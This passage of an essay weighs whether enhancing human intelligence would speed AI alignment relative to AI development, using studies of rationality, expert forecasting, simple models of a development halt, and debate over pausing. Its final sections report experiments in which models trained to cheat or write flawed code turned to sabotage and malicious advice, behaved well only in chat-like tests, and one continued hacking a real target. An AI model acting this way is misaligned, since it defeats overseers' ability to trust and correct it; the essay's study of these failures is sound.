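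Other kinds of bias do go with lower intelligence. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave 331 people of widely varying ability a set of intelligence tests and four tests of rational thinking. Two of the four tested whether people took account of how common something is to begin with. Failing to do so is the mistake that makes an 8 per cent chance feel like a 90 per cent one. The correlation between intelligence and rationality was 0.54, where 1 would mean they rise and fall together perfectly.

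That is a strong relationship by the standards of psychology, but it still implies that the most intelligent people would on average be much less exceptional in rationality. If it held at extreme levels, which nobody can check, a person four standard deviations above the mean in intelligence would on average be about 2.2 above it in rationality, roughly the top 1 in 65 people. Someone at Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations, a level that one person in a trillion reaches, would on average be in about the top 1 in 13,000 for rationality.

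Some of the shortfall may come from poor tests. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, a collection of such tests for researchers, reports that scores on some of them are unreliable and that most studies cover only a few biases. Unreliable scores make a relationship look weaker than it is. But Burgoyne and colleagues partly corrected for this statistically and still found that the two abilities were far from identical. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* attributes much of the difference to thinking dispositions, meaning habits such as looking for evidence against one's own view. Intelligence tests don't measure these habits.

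Benson-Tilsen accepts that very smart people can deceive themselves, but he thinks they would find it harder when the danger felt real to them. People easily talk themselves out of worrying about something abstract that is 20 years away, but hardly anyone jumps off a roof believing he can fly. What feels real depends partly on what a person understands. Someone who knows how viruses spread will recoil from a needle just used on an infected patient, even if it looks clean. A smarter researcher might recoil from a flawed design in the same way. This is plausible, but the experiments on myside bias suggest that she would do so more reliably when looking for flaws than when hoping to finish.

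### Brilliant people on unfamiliar ground

No one has ever aligned a superintelligence, so no one can be an expert at it the way a surgeon is at removing an appendix. So it helps to know how exceptional scientists do when they leave the field that made them famous.

Some very smart researchers are bad at telling whether their own solutions work. Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954, once credited his success to having lots of ideas and throwing away the bad ones. In the 1970s, he and the surgeon Ewan Cameron gave large doses of vitamin C to 100 patients with advanced cancer and reported that they lived three to four times as long as 1,000 patients who hadn't received it. But the two groups weren't matched for the stage of the cancer. The Mayo Clinic then ran three trials in which neither doctors nor patients knew who was getting the vitamin, and found no benefit. Pauling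 dismissed the results. When he developed cancer himself, he had surgery but otherwise chose vitamin C over the standard treatments.

Lilienfeld and colleagues collected about 20 cases of Nobel laureates who held strange beliefs. Luc Montagnier, who shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of HIV, later argued that DNA emits electromagnetic waves and can teleport between test tubes. A journal he had founded accepted one of his papers on the waves two days after he submitted it. These cases show that great ability doesn't guarantee good judgment elsewhere, but they can't show how common the problem is. Most laureates don't seem to hold strange beliefs, and Lilienfeld and colleagues say nobody knows whether laureates hold more of them than other scientists do.

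They do suggest why it might happen. Skill at solving one problem often fails to carry over even to the same problem presented differently. A very intelligent person can also find clever defenses for a belief she holds for bad reasons, and admirers stop contradicting someone with a Nobel Prize. A few studies suggest that intelligent people are slightly more likely to think they are free of the biases they see in others. That would be a particular problem for enhanced researchers, who would have better reason than anyone to believe they were the smartest people alive.

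The nearest thing to a test of whether experts can tell working ideas from failing ones comes from cancer research. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked researchers to predict the results when other laboratories repeated well-known experiments. On average, they gave each repeat a 75 per cent chance of producing a statistically significant result again. None of the five with results did. More frequently cited scientists made better predictions, but those who knew most about the particular topic made worse ones. Five experiments are very few, but the topic experts' worse predictions are a warning for alignment, where the people who judge a proposal may be the ones who have spent their careers on it.

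Economists have done better. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues asked 127 economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of an experiment on education policy, and the economists were much more accurate. But more expertise of that kind doesn't always improve predictions. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academics how hard people would work at a dull task under 15 different schemes of pay and encouragement. The experts beat nonexperts at predicting the size of the effects, though not at ranking the schemes. Among the experts, fame, rank and field made no difference. Slate Star Codex's *Expert Prediction Of Experiments* notes that full professors did no better than PhD students, but also that every field in the survey was close to the subject, so the study couldn't show how a brilliant researcher from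 a distant field such as geology would have done.

DellaVigna and Pope also found that the average of all the experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual ones. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* reports that groups are also quite good at predicting which findings in the social and behavioral sciences other researchers will be able to reproduce. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, so it didn't help the cancer researchers, who nearly all erred in the same direction.

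Habits of thought may matter more than fame or expertise. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting political forecasts from specialists. According to Collins's summary of the results in *Expert Political judgment*, neither long experience nor knowledge of the particular country made much difference. The best forecasters were those Tetlock called foxes, who drew on many small ideas, distrusted grand theories and remembered their past mistakes. They were better at both calibration and discrimination than the hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything. According to *Long range subjective probability*, which revisits Tetlock's data, reviewers often exaggerated how badly his experts did.

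### How fast would the errors have to shrink?

The best direct evidence that intelligence improves calibration comes from a study of 3,946 people over 50 in England. In *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025), the economist Chris Dawson compared how likely they thought they were to reach a certain age with the odds in official life tables. People with higher IQs gave estimates closer to the official odds, and their answers were more consistent when interviewers asked them again in later years. Dawson found the same pattern when he used genetic variants linked to IQ, which makes it more likely that the cause was intelligence itself rather than, say, a wealthy upbringing. *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan* (Dolan, 2025) reports that each additional standard deviation of IQ was associated with errors almost 20 per cent smaller. Dawson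 told Dolan he saw no reason why other kinds of prediction should be different, but had no evidence for this.

We can apply that rate to the Bayes example, where researchers with an IQ of 160 would start by accepting 10 per cent of failing proposals. Raising their IQ to 205 adds three standard deviations. If each standard deviation cut mistaken acceptances by a fifth, they would accept about 5 per cent of failing proposals, and the chance that an accepted proposal works would rise from 8 per cent to 15. Reaching 0.1 per cent would take about 21 standard deviations. These figures are only a rough guide, because guessing one's own lifespan is very different from judging an alignment proposal. But they show that Yudkowsky and Soares need a much more dramatic improvement than a steady one of the size Dawson measured.

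Such jumps do happen. Most trick proofs that one equals two hide a division by zero. A pupil who has never heard of the rule against this may accept one after another, however carefully she reads. Once she understands the rule, her error rate on these proofs falls at once to almost nothing.

This kind of change would remove a flaw nobody can see, and it's the best reason to think a few people with extraordinary ability could make a large difference. But the pupil didn't need a higher IQ, because a teacher told her the rule. Nobody knows whether alignment has a rule like that, or whether ordinary researchers would find it given enough time.

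Enhancement could also be combined with selection and training. If every child gained 15 IQ points, the country with a million births a year would have about 1,350 children born each year with an IQ above 160. If the correlation of 0.54 holds among them, about 30 would also be more than four standard deviations above the mean in rationality. A project could look for those people and test them on predictions with known answers before trusting them with anything else. It could also pay some of them to attack the others' proposals, since intelligence seems to reduce bias most when people know they are supposed to look for a mistake. Alignment itself would give them little practice. As one forum commenter pointed out, people usually develop good intuitions by working on a problem until they can feel how it behaves, but alignment researchers seldom get a signal that they are going in the right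 direction.

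## Would smarter people also bring unaligned AI closer?

Suppose that aligning a superintelligence needs 60 years of work at today's pace, and building an unaligned one needs 20. If enhancing human intelligence doubles the pace of both, they take 30 years and 10. The unaligned AI still comes first, and it arrives in ten years instead of 20.

Enhancement can change which finishes first only by speeding up alignment more than AI development, which is called differential acceleration. If alignment would otherwise take 60 years and AI development 20, alignment finishes first only if its speedup factor is more than three times that of AI development. Making alignment four times as fast and AI development twice as fast still isn't enough, because alignment would take 15 years and AI development 10.

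A halt would stop AI development while alignment research continued. At today's pace, it would have to last 40 years for alignment to catch up. If enhancement doubled the speed of both AI development and alignment research, 20 years would be enough. So a doubling that does harm without a halt would make a halt much easier to sustain. These figures count from the day the enhanced researchers start work, and AI development must not have finished before then.

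Some AI development would probably continue despite a halt. If it continued at half speed, it would take 40 years and alignment would take 60. Doubling both speeds would shorten these to 20 and 30 years, so AI would still come first. If AI development continued at a quarter of its speed, it would take 80 years, and alignment would come first with or without enhancement. An incomplete halt can therefore still work, unless enhanced people are especially good at the AI research that continues.

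### Where rare talent matters most

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA) himself, collected the arguments that it would do harm. (X-risk is the risk of a catastrophe as final as extinction.) He thinks many of these arguments are wrong or misleading as he presents them, though some give him real pause.

Benson-Tilsen imagines gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, open to anyone who wants them. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind an institution that picks altruistic researchers, but Benson-Tilsen thinks that reserving enhancement for good people is mostly infeasible and ethically fraught. Parents who want a healthy, clever child are not committing that child to alignment research. Open access is also a stricter test, since the case for enhancement is stronger if it lowers the risk even when anyone can have it.

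He divides AI research roughly into "red" and "blue". Red research tries ideas that already work on a huge scale, with expensive training runs and large salaries. Blue research looks for new ideas, as when a student with a notebook and an ordinary laptop tries to work out how a mind could learn from a single example. At any given time, red research is more likely to set off a runaway improvement in AI, but blue research contributes more to advanced AI in the long run.

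Benson-Tilsen guesses that enhancement would directly speed up blue research more than red, because blue research depends more on very hard ideas and less on money. Its technical puzzles may also appeal to very clever people, especially those who like to work alone. Blue research is also much harder to regulate, because inspectors can look for a large data centre's chips, electricity use and heat, but would struggle even to define which notebooks to ban.

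Red research would benefit in other ways. Enhanced people could gain money and status from it, and it has grown quickly despite years of warnings about extinction. Enhanced children who grow up hearing about the danger may well still join the field for the salaries. Even before any of them had left school, AI companies might hurry to finish so that enhanced people couldn't overtake or stop them, and a government might do the same if a rival were enhancing its citizens and not sharing the method.

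The same talent may produce less progress in alignment than in building AI. People who build AI can try many things and quickly see which ones work, and they can combine a new training method with dozens of existing designs. The most important alignment problems mostly appear only in AI more advanced than anyone has built, so experiments on today's systems reveal less about them. Advances in neighboring fields also help the two unevenly. For example, faster chips make it easier to build AI of any kind but do little to help people make it safe.

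Benson-Tilsen compares alignment to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mathematicians have proved that whole families of strategies can't settle it. A newcomer has to understand those results first, or she will probably spend years on a strategy that others have already ruled out. If alignment is like this, a thousand newcomers can't simply divide the work. Alignment also requires patience, humility and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own reasoning, and these may not rise much with IQ.

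To estimate how much this matters, suppose that enhanced people do the part of the work that intelligence limits three times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. If that part used to take a share p of the total time, the new total is the old one multiplied by (1 − p + p/3). This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. The values of p in the table are invented.

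| Share of the work that intelligence limits | Years to align | Years to unaligned AI | Halt needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 60 | 20 | 40 years |
| 50% of alignment, 80% of AI development | 40 | 9 | 31 years |
| 90% of alignment, 40% of AI development | 24 | 15 | 9 years |

The second row fits Benson-Tilsen's objections. The third fits the view that AI companies mainly lack chips and electricity, while alignment researchers mainly lack insight. Without a halt, unaligned AI comes first in both. Even in the third row, alignment would come first only if enhanced people did their part of the work almost eight times as fast.

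But enhancement shortens the halt needed in both rows. It would lengthen the halt only if it took more years off AI development than off alignment, and it can take at most 20 years off AI development. This calculation favors enhancement as long as the halt stops all AI development, including the blue research that inspectors can't see.

### More researchers or better ones

The worry predates the current interest in enhancement. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), Yudkowsky considered the idea that a richer world would produce more geniuses, some of whom could work on Friendly AI (FAI). He pointed out that it would also produce more geniuses working on unfriendly AI.

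He expected unaligned AI to benefit more, because people could assemble it from many separate pieces and make up for missing ideas with computing power. Aligned AI would need a long series of insights, each building on the last. He therefore thought slower economic growth was probably good news, and said he would rather have a deadline of 2055 than 2035.

When a problem requires a series of insights, smarter researchers may speed up progress more than additional ones would. Suppose alignment needs six discoveries, each of which takes ten years and depends on the one before. Hiring ten times as many people of the same ability might barely shorten the 60 years, but people who could make each discovery in five years would finish in 30. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen similarly says that alignment benefits most from more extremely smart people, whereas AI development also benefits from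 more people who are only somewhat smart.

If that is right, weak enhancement could do more harm than strong enhancement. Parents can already pay to have the best of ten embryos selected, which mostly produces more people of a kind that already exists. Methods that might produce people more capable than anyone alive still need years of laboratory work. So the kind of enhancement that helps AI development most would come first.

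Many readers of Yudkowsky's post disagreed with him. One wrote that slowing everything down equally would only change the date. Another argued that institutions such as peer review already help mathematicians divide up work that seems to need a single mind. A third thought alignment was such a small field that a few more people or a little more money would matter far more to it than to AI research as a whole. The third point was stronger in 2013, when hardly anyone worked on alignment.

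Experts haven't settled the matter since. A reply to a question on the same forum, *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, cites an interview in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears to reject Yudkowsky's claim. AI development may also contain steps that nobody can rush. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers what happens if AI takes over research and supplies huge numbers of simulated researchers. Depending on how severe they are, limits on dividing the work could have no effect, slow the resulting explosion of technology or prevent it. The same limits would apply to a large generation of enhanced humans.

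### Laws and habits

Making and enforcing a halt is a third kind of work, and enhancement may speed it up least. Officials would need to have the danger explained to them, then take it in, argue about it and negotiate, and nearly all of them would be busy and unenhanced. Smarter advisers could write better briefings, but they couldn't make ministers read them sooner or foreign governments trust them.

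Benson-Tilsen worries that a small change in the balance between researchers and regulators could have a large effect, and gives tax evasion and film piracy as examples. A tax office can cope with a few clever evaders, but once enough people learn a trick that inspectors can't follow, the rule may stop working for everybody. Enhanced people would also be harder to supervise, since officials would have more trouble understanding their work or noticing their lies or mistakes.

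Enhancement could also weaken the halt by causing conflict. Countries that quarrelled over engineered children would find it harder to agree on AI, and a government that defied a ban on enhancement might defy a ban on AI too. The first parents to use a controversial technology might be unusually confident and willing to break rules, and might pass those attitudes on to their children. If the children were persecuted, some might stop caring what happened to everyone else.

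These predictions about families are guesses, as Benson-Tilsen acknowledges. The danger of a disputed treaty seems more serious, because a halt requires governments that already distrust one another to cooperate.

The general fear is that people would gain power faster than judgment. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength. She could do a great deal of damage unless she also had an adult's self-control.

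Philosophers have debated a similar problem for years. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu hold that a wicked minority could use greater intelligence to cause irreversible destruction, so society should urgently pursue moral enhancement before cognitive enhancement. John Harris objects that this would delay progress that saves lives. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that it would threaten moral enhancement itself. Carter and Gordon's *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) questions whether anyone could separate the two kinds of enhancement, because improving someone's thinking partly involves aiming at moral goods.

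People with good intentions could build an unaligned AI by mistake. If a researcher is trying to cure her father's illness, making her kinder might only make her hurry. She would need caution, which is different from both kindness and intelligence.

### The case for going ahead

Benson-Tilsen still favors enhancement. In *New cause area* (March 2026), which links to both sides of his argument, he wrote that he thinks enhancement would probably help but isn't sure. He gave his main reasons earlier, in part 1 of *HIA and X-risk*.

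One is the reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord (2006) developed to detect a bias toward leaving things as they are. Someone who opposes making people smarter should consider whether making them less smart would be better. If she thinks both changes would be bad, she needs to explain why today's level is the best one. Benson-Tilsen doubts that lower intelligence would reduce the risk from AI and finds it implausible that the present level is ideal, so he concludes that higher intelligence would probably reduce the risk.

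The test is useful, but a critic can pass it in several ways. She might say that laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a fast change in either direction would disrupt them, a reply that Benson-Tilsen himself records in part 2. Or she might accept that lower intelligence would help. If everyone worked at half speed, alignment would take 120 years and unaligned AI would take 40. Unaligned AI would still come first, but people would have 20 more years to live. Yudkowsky's wish for slower economic growth followed much the same logic. And if the risk is highest between Dai's two thresholds of ability, a small increase in intelligence could be harmful even though a large one would help.

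He also argues, using surgery as an example, that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones, so extra brainpower should help alignment more than it helps AI development.

This explains why alignment might need 60 years when unaligned AI needs only 20. It also gives some support to the third row of the table, since AI developers can often replace missing ideas with trial and error. But it doesn't show that enhancement would speed up alignment more than three times as much as it would speed up unaligned AI.

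Benson-Tilsen also hopes that smarter AI researchers would see the danger and stop. He argues that most leaders of AI research don't want everyone to die, and that smarter people can more easily work out where a technology is heading. He adds that AI researchers today can dismiss clever critics who know less about AI than they do, but would find it harder to carry on if thousands of people who were obviously smarter and better informed told them to stop.

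So far, seeing the danger hasn't been enough to make AI companies stop. Chief scientists and cofounders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development. They warned of a real risk that AI progress will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. Their companies are still building more capable systems. A researcher who expects a rival to go ahead may think that stopping alone achieves nothing, and a higher IQ wouldn't make that belief false. It might help her negotiate an agreement for everyone to stop, or keep to an existing one.

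Benson-Tilsen's general answer to such difficulties is that if society keeps steering clever people into dangerous work, that is itself a hard problem, and solving it may also take more brainpower. He sometimes doubts the sincerity of people who raise the objection but don't try to fix the society they describe, though their sincerity doesn't affect whether they are right. His answer also assumes that the enhanced people who repair society will finish before those who build AI.

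### The clever people who already exist

Many exceptionally able people already exist, so we can see what they do without waiting for enhancement. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145. Almost none of them are trying to do anything about the risk from AI, the commenter wrote, giving the mathematician Terence Tao as an example of someone who isn't. Perhaps they had never thought about AI ten years ago, but in the commenter's view that excuse no longer works. The commenter concluded that intelligence does surprisingly little for strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act accordingly. If so, more intelligence might mainly create new and harder problems.

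The number is open to dispute because it applies a bell curve with an average of 100 to the whole world, but test-makers set that average in rich, healthy countries. When the commenter asked an AI model to redo the calculation with a world average of 90, the answer fell to about one million. A version based on national averages gave 7.5 million, and changing one assumption about China lowered that to between six and seven million. Benson-Tilsen warned that such national figures can be badly biased, for example when researchers test people only in the largest cities. Small changes in the average greatly change counts this far out on a bell curve, so any of these numbers could be far off.

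The commenter's argument holds even with the lowest count. *FAQ isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* puts the number of people working on AI safety at very roughly 3,000. Even if all of them had IQs above 145, they would be only about one in 330 people with IQs that high if there are one million such people, or one in 3,700 if there are 11 million.

A similar calculation would make almost any cause look neglected. Only a tiny share of very clever people study malaria, but that doesn't mean intelligence is useless against it. Three thousand people are only about one in every 2.7 million people in the world. If most of them are exceptionally able, ability makes a person far more likely to work on AI safety, even though nearly all able people do something else.

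Benson-Tilsen agreed that it is worth asking how much strategic competence the world would have after large-scale enhancement. His tentative answer is that strategic competence, like wisdom, deep philosophical ability or skill at organizing large groups, requires high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has identified. Someone who has those traits can do much more with a higher IQ. Someone who lacks them can partly make up for it with intelligence, but only with a lot of it and the right ideas to start from. He concludes that enhancement would still be very valuable, as would good parenting and a healthier intellectual culture.

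Suppose, as a made-up figure, that one in 100 very clever people has these other traits. In the country where everyone gained 15 IQ points, about 13 of the 1,350 children born each year with an IQ above 160 would have them. Without the gain, one child with both that IQ and those traits would be born every three years. But the other 1,337 children would be just as clever, and many of them might want to build AI.

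Even the 13 might have little influence. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and that IQ is only modestly related to income. A few good strategists could solve a technical problem on their own, but they couldn't impose a halt. An AI company can put a clever engineer to work without having to convince the public.

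The most useful career data would therefore compare the number of people who build AI with the number who work on alignment, at several levels of ability. If there were ten builders for every alignment researcher both among people with IQs above 130 and among those above 160, adding more people above 160 would not change the balance. If the ratio were three to one above 160, enhancement would shift the balance toward alignment, even though most enhanced people who worked on AI would still be builders. A few famous careers are too small a sample to show such a trend.

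People's current career choices also depend on current salaries. Under a halt, no company could legally pay enhanced graduates to build more capable AI, so the figures for today's large laboratories would be a poor guide to what those graduates would do. The theorists who work on blue research for little money would be a better guide, since a halt would do the least to stop them.

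## What does more time achieve without smarter people?

A halt would give alignment researchers more time even if nobody became smarter. In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser thought humanity mainly lacked the time to solve alignment, while Wei Dai thought it mainly lacked the ability. A simple model can represent either view.

### Progress under a ceiling

Let s be the chance that the people working on alignment could ever solve it, however long they had. Let k be their rate of progress, which is roughly the chance that they find the solution in any given year if it is within their reach. Then:

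chance of a solution by year T = s × (1 − e^(−kT))

As the years pass, the part in brackets rises from zero towards one, so the chance of a solution also rises but can never exceed s. Enhancement might raise both s and k.

For illustration, suppose s is 0.3 and k is 0.03. Twenty years of work would then give a 14 per cent chance of a solution, and 100 years would give 29 per cent. All later years combined would add less than two percentage points.

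| Researchers | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's (s = 0.3, k = 0.03) | 14% | 23% | 29% | 30% |
| Twice as fast (k = 0.06) | 21% | 29% | 30% | 30% |
| Twice as likely to be able to solve it (s = 0.6) | 27% | 47% | 57% | 60% |
| Both | 42% | 57% | 60% | 60% |

Muehlhauser thinks s is high and k is low, so a century without a race would probably be enough. Dai thinks s is close to zero for people of ordinary ability, so a century would achieve almost nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares lean towards Dai's view. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they point out that there is no guarantee that the problems people face are within their ability, and that some are too hard even for the best scientists alive.

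A long halt would gradually show whether people can solve alignment without enhancement. If researchers no smarter than today's worked for 20 years without success, the probability that they could ever solve it would fall from 30 per cent to 19 per cent. After 100 years without success it would be about 2 per cent, and the case for enhancement would be much stronger.

The model includes only solutions that work, but with more time researchers would also produce more proposals that look right and aren't. In the earlier example, only 8 per cent of accepted proposals work, whether the researchers go through 1,000 proposals or 10,000. If they build the first one they accept, extra years make it more likely to work only if they spend some of that time on checking.

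### How fast do people solve hard problems?

Mathematics offers some evidence about k. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal describes how the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia and worked out how long each had stayed open. The share still unsolved falls exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years, which corresponds to a k of about 0.006. If k were the same for alignment and s were 0.3, researchers would have a 3 per cent chance of success in 20 years and a 13 per cent chance in 100.

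The same curve is more encouraging about s. If many conjectures were permanently beyond human mathematicians, the curve should level off, and it doesn't seem to. But people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, and parts of the curve rest on very few cases. Mathematicians can also find a hole in a proof and try again, so their record is little evidence about problems where one failure rules out another attempt.

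The half-life is also based on humans working without AI. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that on 1 August OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by a single model, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. A halt to developing more capable AI could leave such models in use, so the mathematical parts of alignment might go much faster than past progress suggests.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delaying superintelligence gives people more time to work on alignment but also exposes them for longer to other threats, such as engineered diseases, that a superintelligence might have removed. Delay therefore tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with the other risks.

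This is easy to add to the model. Suppose that each year there is a chance h that something ends the work for good, whether a catastrophe or the collapse of the halt. The chance that a solution comes first is then:

s × k ÷ (k + h)

With h at 2 per cent a year, today's researchers would have an 18 per cent chance instead of 30 per cent. Doubling their speed would raise it to about 23 per cent, and doubling s would raise it to 36 per cent. Faster work helps more when the available time is uncertain, but it can't raise the chance above the 30 per cent ceiling.

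### What researchers could do during a halt

Some alignment work needs no new AI at all, and some can't start until the new AI exists.

| Work | Possible during a halt? |
|---|---|
| Theory and philosophy, such as defining what it means to share someone's intention | Yes |
| Training new researchers | Yes |
| Interpretability, which means working out from a model's internals how it reaches its answers | Yes, on existing models |
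| Experiments on how training shapes behavior | Yes, up to the level of existing models |
| Supervising an AI smarter than its supervisors | Only with stand-ins |
| Testing the design that will become a superintelligence | No |

Matuschak notes in *Slow down AI* that much of the progress in interpretability has come from very small systems. But he thinks training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce better-rated ones, probably works better on more advanced systems. Researchers can't learn much about getting a model to carry out a request as intended if the model is too weak to understand the request.

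Making existing models safe would keep researchers busy for a long time. One forum writer compared aligning future AI today to making jet airliners safe in the age of the propeller plane. A commenter replied that today's models, the propeller planes in this analogy, were not yet safe. The commenter said engineers had tricks that mostly kept the planes in the air, but one occasionally crashed for reasons nobody fully understood.

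Without building new models, researchers could also test whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. They could develop a method on a weak existing model, write down what they expect it to do on a stronger one, and then try it. But they could test only up to the strongest model that existed when the halt began, and the gap between that model and a superintelligence may be larger than any gap between the existing models.

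The researchers are fixed in the model, but during a century-long halt the field would replace its members several times. Newcomers would start from better textbooks, as today's teenagers do with calculus, and there might be far more of them. So s could rise somewhat without any enhancement. But Benson-Tilsen suspects, roughly, that alignment needs someone more able than anyone ever born. If that's right, ordinary births are very unlikely to produce such a person.

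Some of the extra time could go to work other than research. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, also mentions developing security measures and strengthening oversight, neither of which obviously requires smarter people.

### Preparing without practising

Some people doubt that preparation achieves much without practice. In one forum exchange, a sceptic gave the example of game consoles. The mathematics meant to stop a console from running pirated software is sound, and nobody has broken it directly. Hackers instead exploit mistakes in how the manufacturer applied it, which are then fixed in the next version. The sceptic thought that 20 years of research before releasing the next console would prevent few of these mistakes.

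The sceptic's opponent accepted that good cryptography doesn't make a console secure, but pointed out that a console without it would be much less secure. He also argued that people fear a superintelligence largely because it could think for the equivalent of centuries before it acted. Unless preparation helps a lot, a superintelligence is less dangerous than people fear, and if it does help a lot, a halt lets humans benefit from it too.

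This is a good reply to the claim that preparation is useless in general. But researchers during a halt would have to prepare without a superintelligence to study, while a superintelligence could study the people it meant to outwit.

### The feedback-loop objection

Researchers normally train a model, see how it misbehaves, change the training and check whether the next model does better. In a 2023 debate summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause in AI development would break this loop. Researchers would have to keep testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, which she thought they could already align fairly well.

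Belrose's evidence was the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, which she called the last pause. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. She thought this work had done very little good and perhaps some harm, because it left the field with misleading ideas. MIRI, which did much of it, has said that its main research push largely failed.

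Daniel Filan, another participant, objected that some of the early theory had held up. Bostrom's 2014 book described something like the direction that alignment research later took. The comparison also favors Belrose's case because very few people worked on alignment before 2020, and they had almost nothing to study. A halt that began now would leave a much larger field with many capable models to study, including ones that prove famous theorems and break into computer systems.

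Still, events since 2023 support her view more than the case for stopping at GPT-4. Researchers have since seen models misbehave during long tasks that GPT-4 could not have carried out, so they needed the later models to study that behavior. A halt today would presumably hide other problems in the same way.

Belrose also expected the end of a pause to be dangerous. Chip performance for a given price had been doubling every two and a half years. If that continued while AI development stopped, developers would get 16 times as much computing power for their money after ten years, 256 times as much after 20, and about 4,000 times as much after the 30 years that enhancement might need. If the halt then ended suddenly, they could skip the intermediate models that researchers would have learned from. This is a strong argument against halting AI while chips keep improving, but it is weaker if the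 halt also covers chips or ends gradually.

### Do lessons from weaker models carry over?

Belrose's objection depends on the assumption that studying today's models teaches researchers how to align future ones. In the same debate, she said companies' success in getting language models to behave was a sign that alignment was going well. Others, including the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, thought a model might learn to say nice things to people who had power over it while having different goals. Researchers could then learn nothing from good behavior about what a stronger model would do once nobody could correct it.

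Astral Codex Ten reported that the debate left this question unresolved. Later experiments have tested parts of it by studying how training *generalizes*, or how it affects a model's behavior in situations the training did not include.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class. So the models seem to have learned something about what kind of assistant would write such code, as well as how to write it.

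This result gives some support to each side. The effect surprised the team and was strongest in two of the more capable models they tested, so a field limited to weak models might have missed it. But later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect in models with only half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Once researchers knew what to look for, they could study it in models that a halt would not need to forbid.

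An experiment that Anthropic researchers published in November 2025 bears more directly on the dispute. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, which nobody had trained it to do. The researchers then gave it ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked alone on longer tasks.

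Someone who had seen only the chats would have thought the training had worked, which is the failure Byrnes worried about, on a small scale. But the researchers found the problem and ways to remedy it, so the loop Belrose described worked here. Safety training on a wider variety of situations helped. So did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those particular tasks, which kept it from learning to be malicious in general.

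More time had not solved alignment for the more capable models of 2026. Claude Mythos 5 had been through far more safety training than the models of 2023, but it carried on with its hacking exercise even when Anthropic made it clearer that the target was real. Anthropic still didn't know in advance where the model's good behavior would stop.

Together, these results count against the strongest version of each position. Researchers can learn something from good behavior in a weak or familiar setting, because the effects of training sometimes spread much further than anyone intended. But they can't learn enough to predict behavior in a new setting, and every remedy depended on seeing the failure first, which would be too late on the first critical try.

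So k would probably change during a halt. Researchers have found many failures in existing models that they can't yet explain, so progress might be quick for some years. It would slow once they had run the experiments those models allow.

### Pausing late, or in steps

If researchers learn most from advanced models, the best time to pause may be later. In *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls this the "surgical pause". A leading developer would continue until just before AI became dangerous, then pause for as long as its lead over competitors allowed. A developer two years ahead would pause for slightly less than two years. Alexander acknowledges that nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous or how large the lead is.

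A surgical pause therefore depends on both progress in making AI safe and the ability to judge how risky the next step would be. Carlsmith (2026) treats the second as a separate requirement in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Researchers who were good at fixing models but poor at judging risk would stop too late.

Later proposals replace the single pause with a long series of small steps. One forum writer suggested slowing AI so that as much progress as it made in 2025 would take five to ten years. A commenter preferred complete stops between steps, with the next step allowed only after broad agreement that scientists understood the most powerful existing systems. A plan reported in Axios' *First look* (2026) would have companies in several countries scale up slowly, so that development that might otherwise take a year would take perhaps ten.

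Proceeding in steps keeps the feedback loop working and avoids the sudden jump at the end of a halt, but each step also brings the danger closer. Another commenter asked how anyone would know that the next step was safe, and thought the only new evidence from the last one was that everybody was still alive. The experiments of 2025 revealed a good deal more than that, but the worry is justified for the most important step, because a series of safe steps doesn't show that the next one is safe if the next model is the first that could take control.

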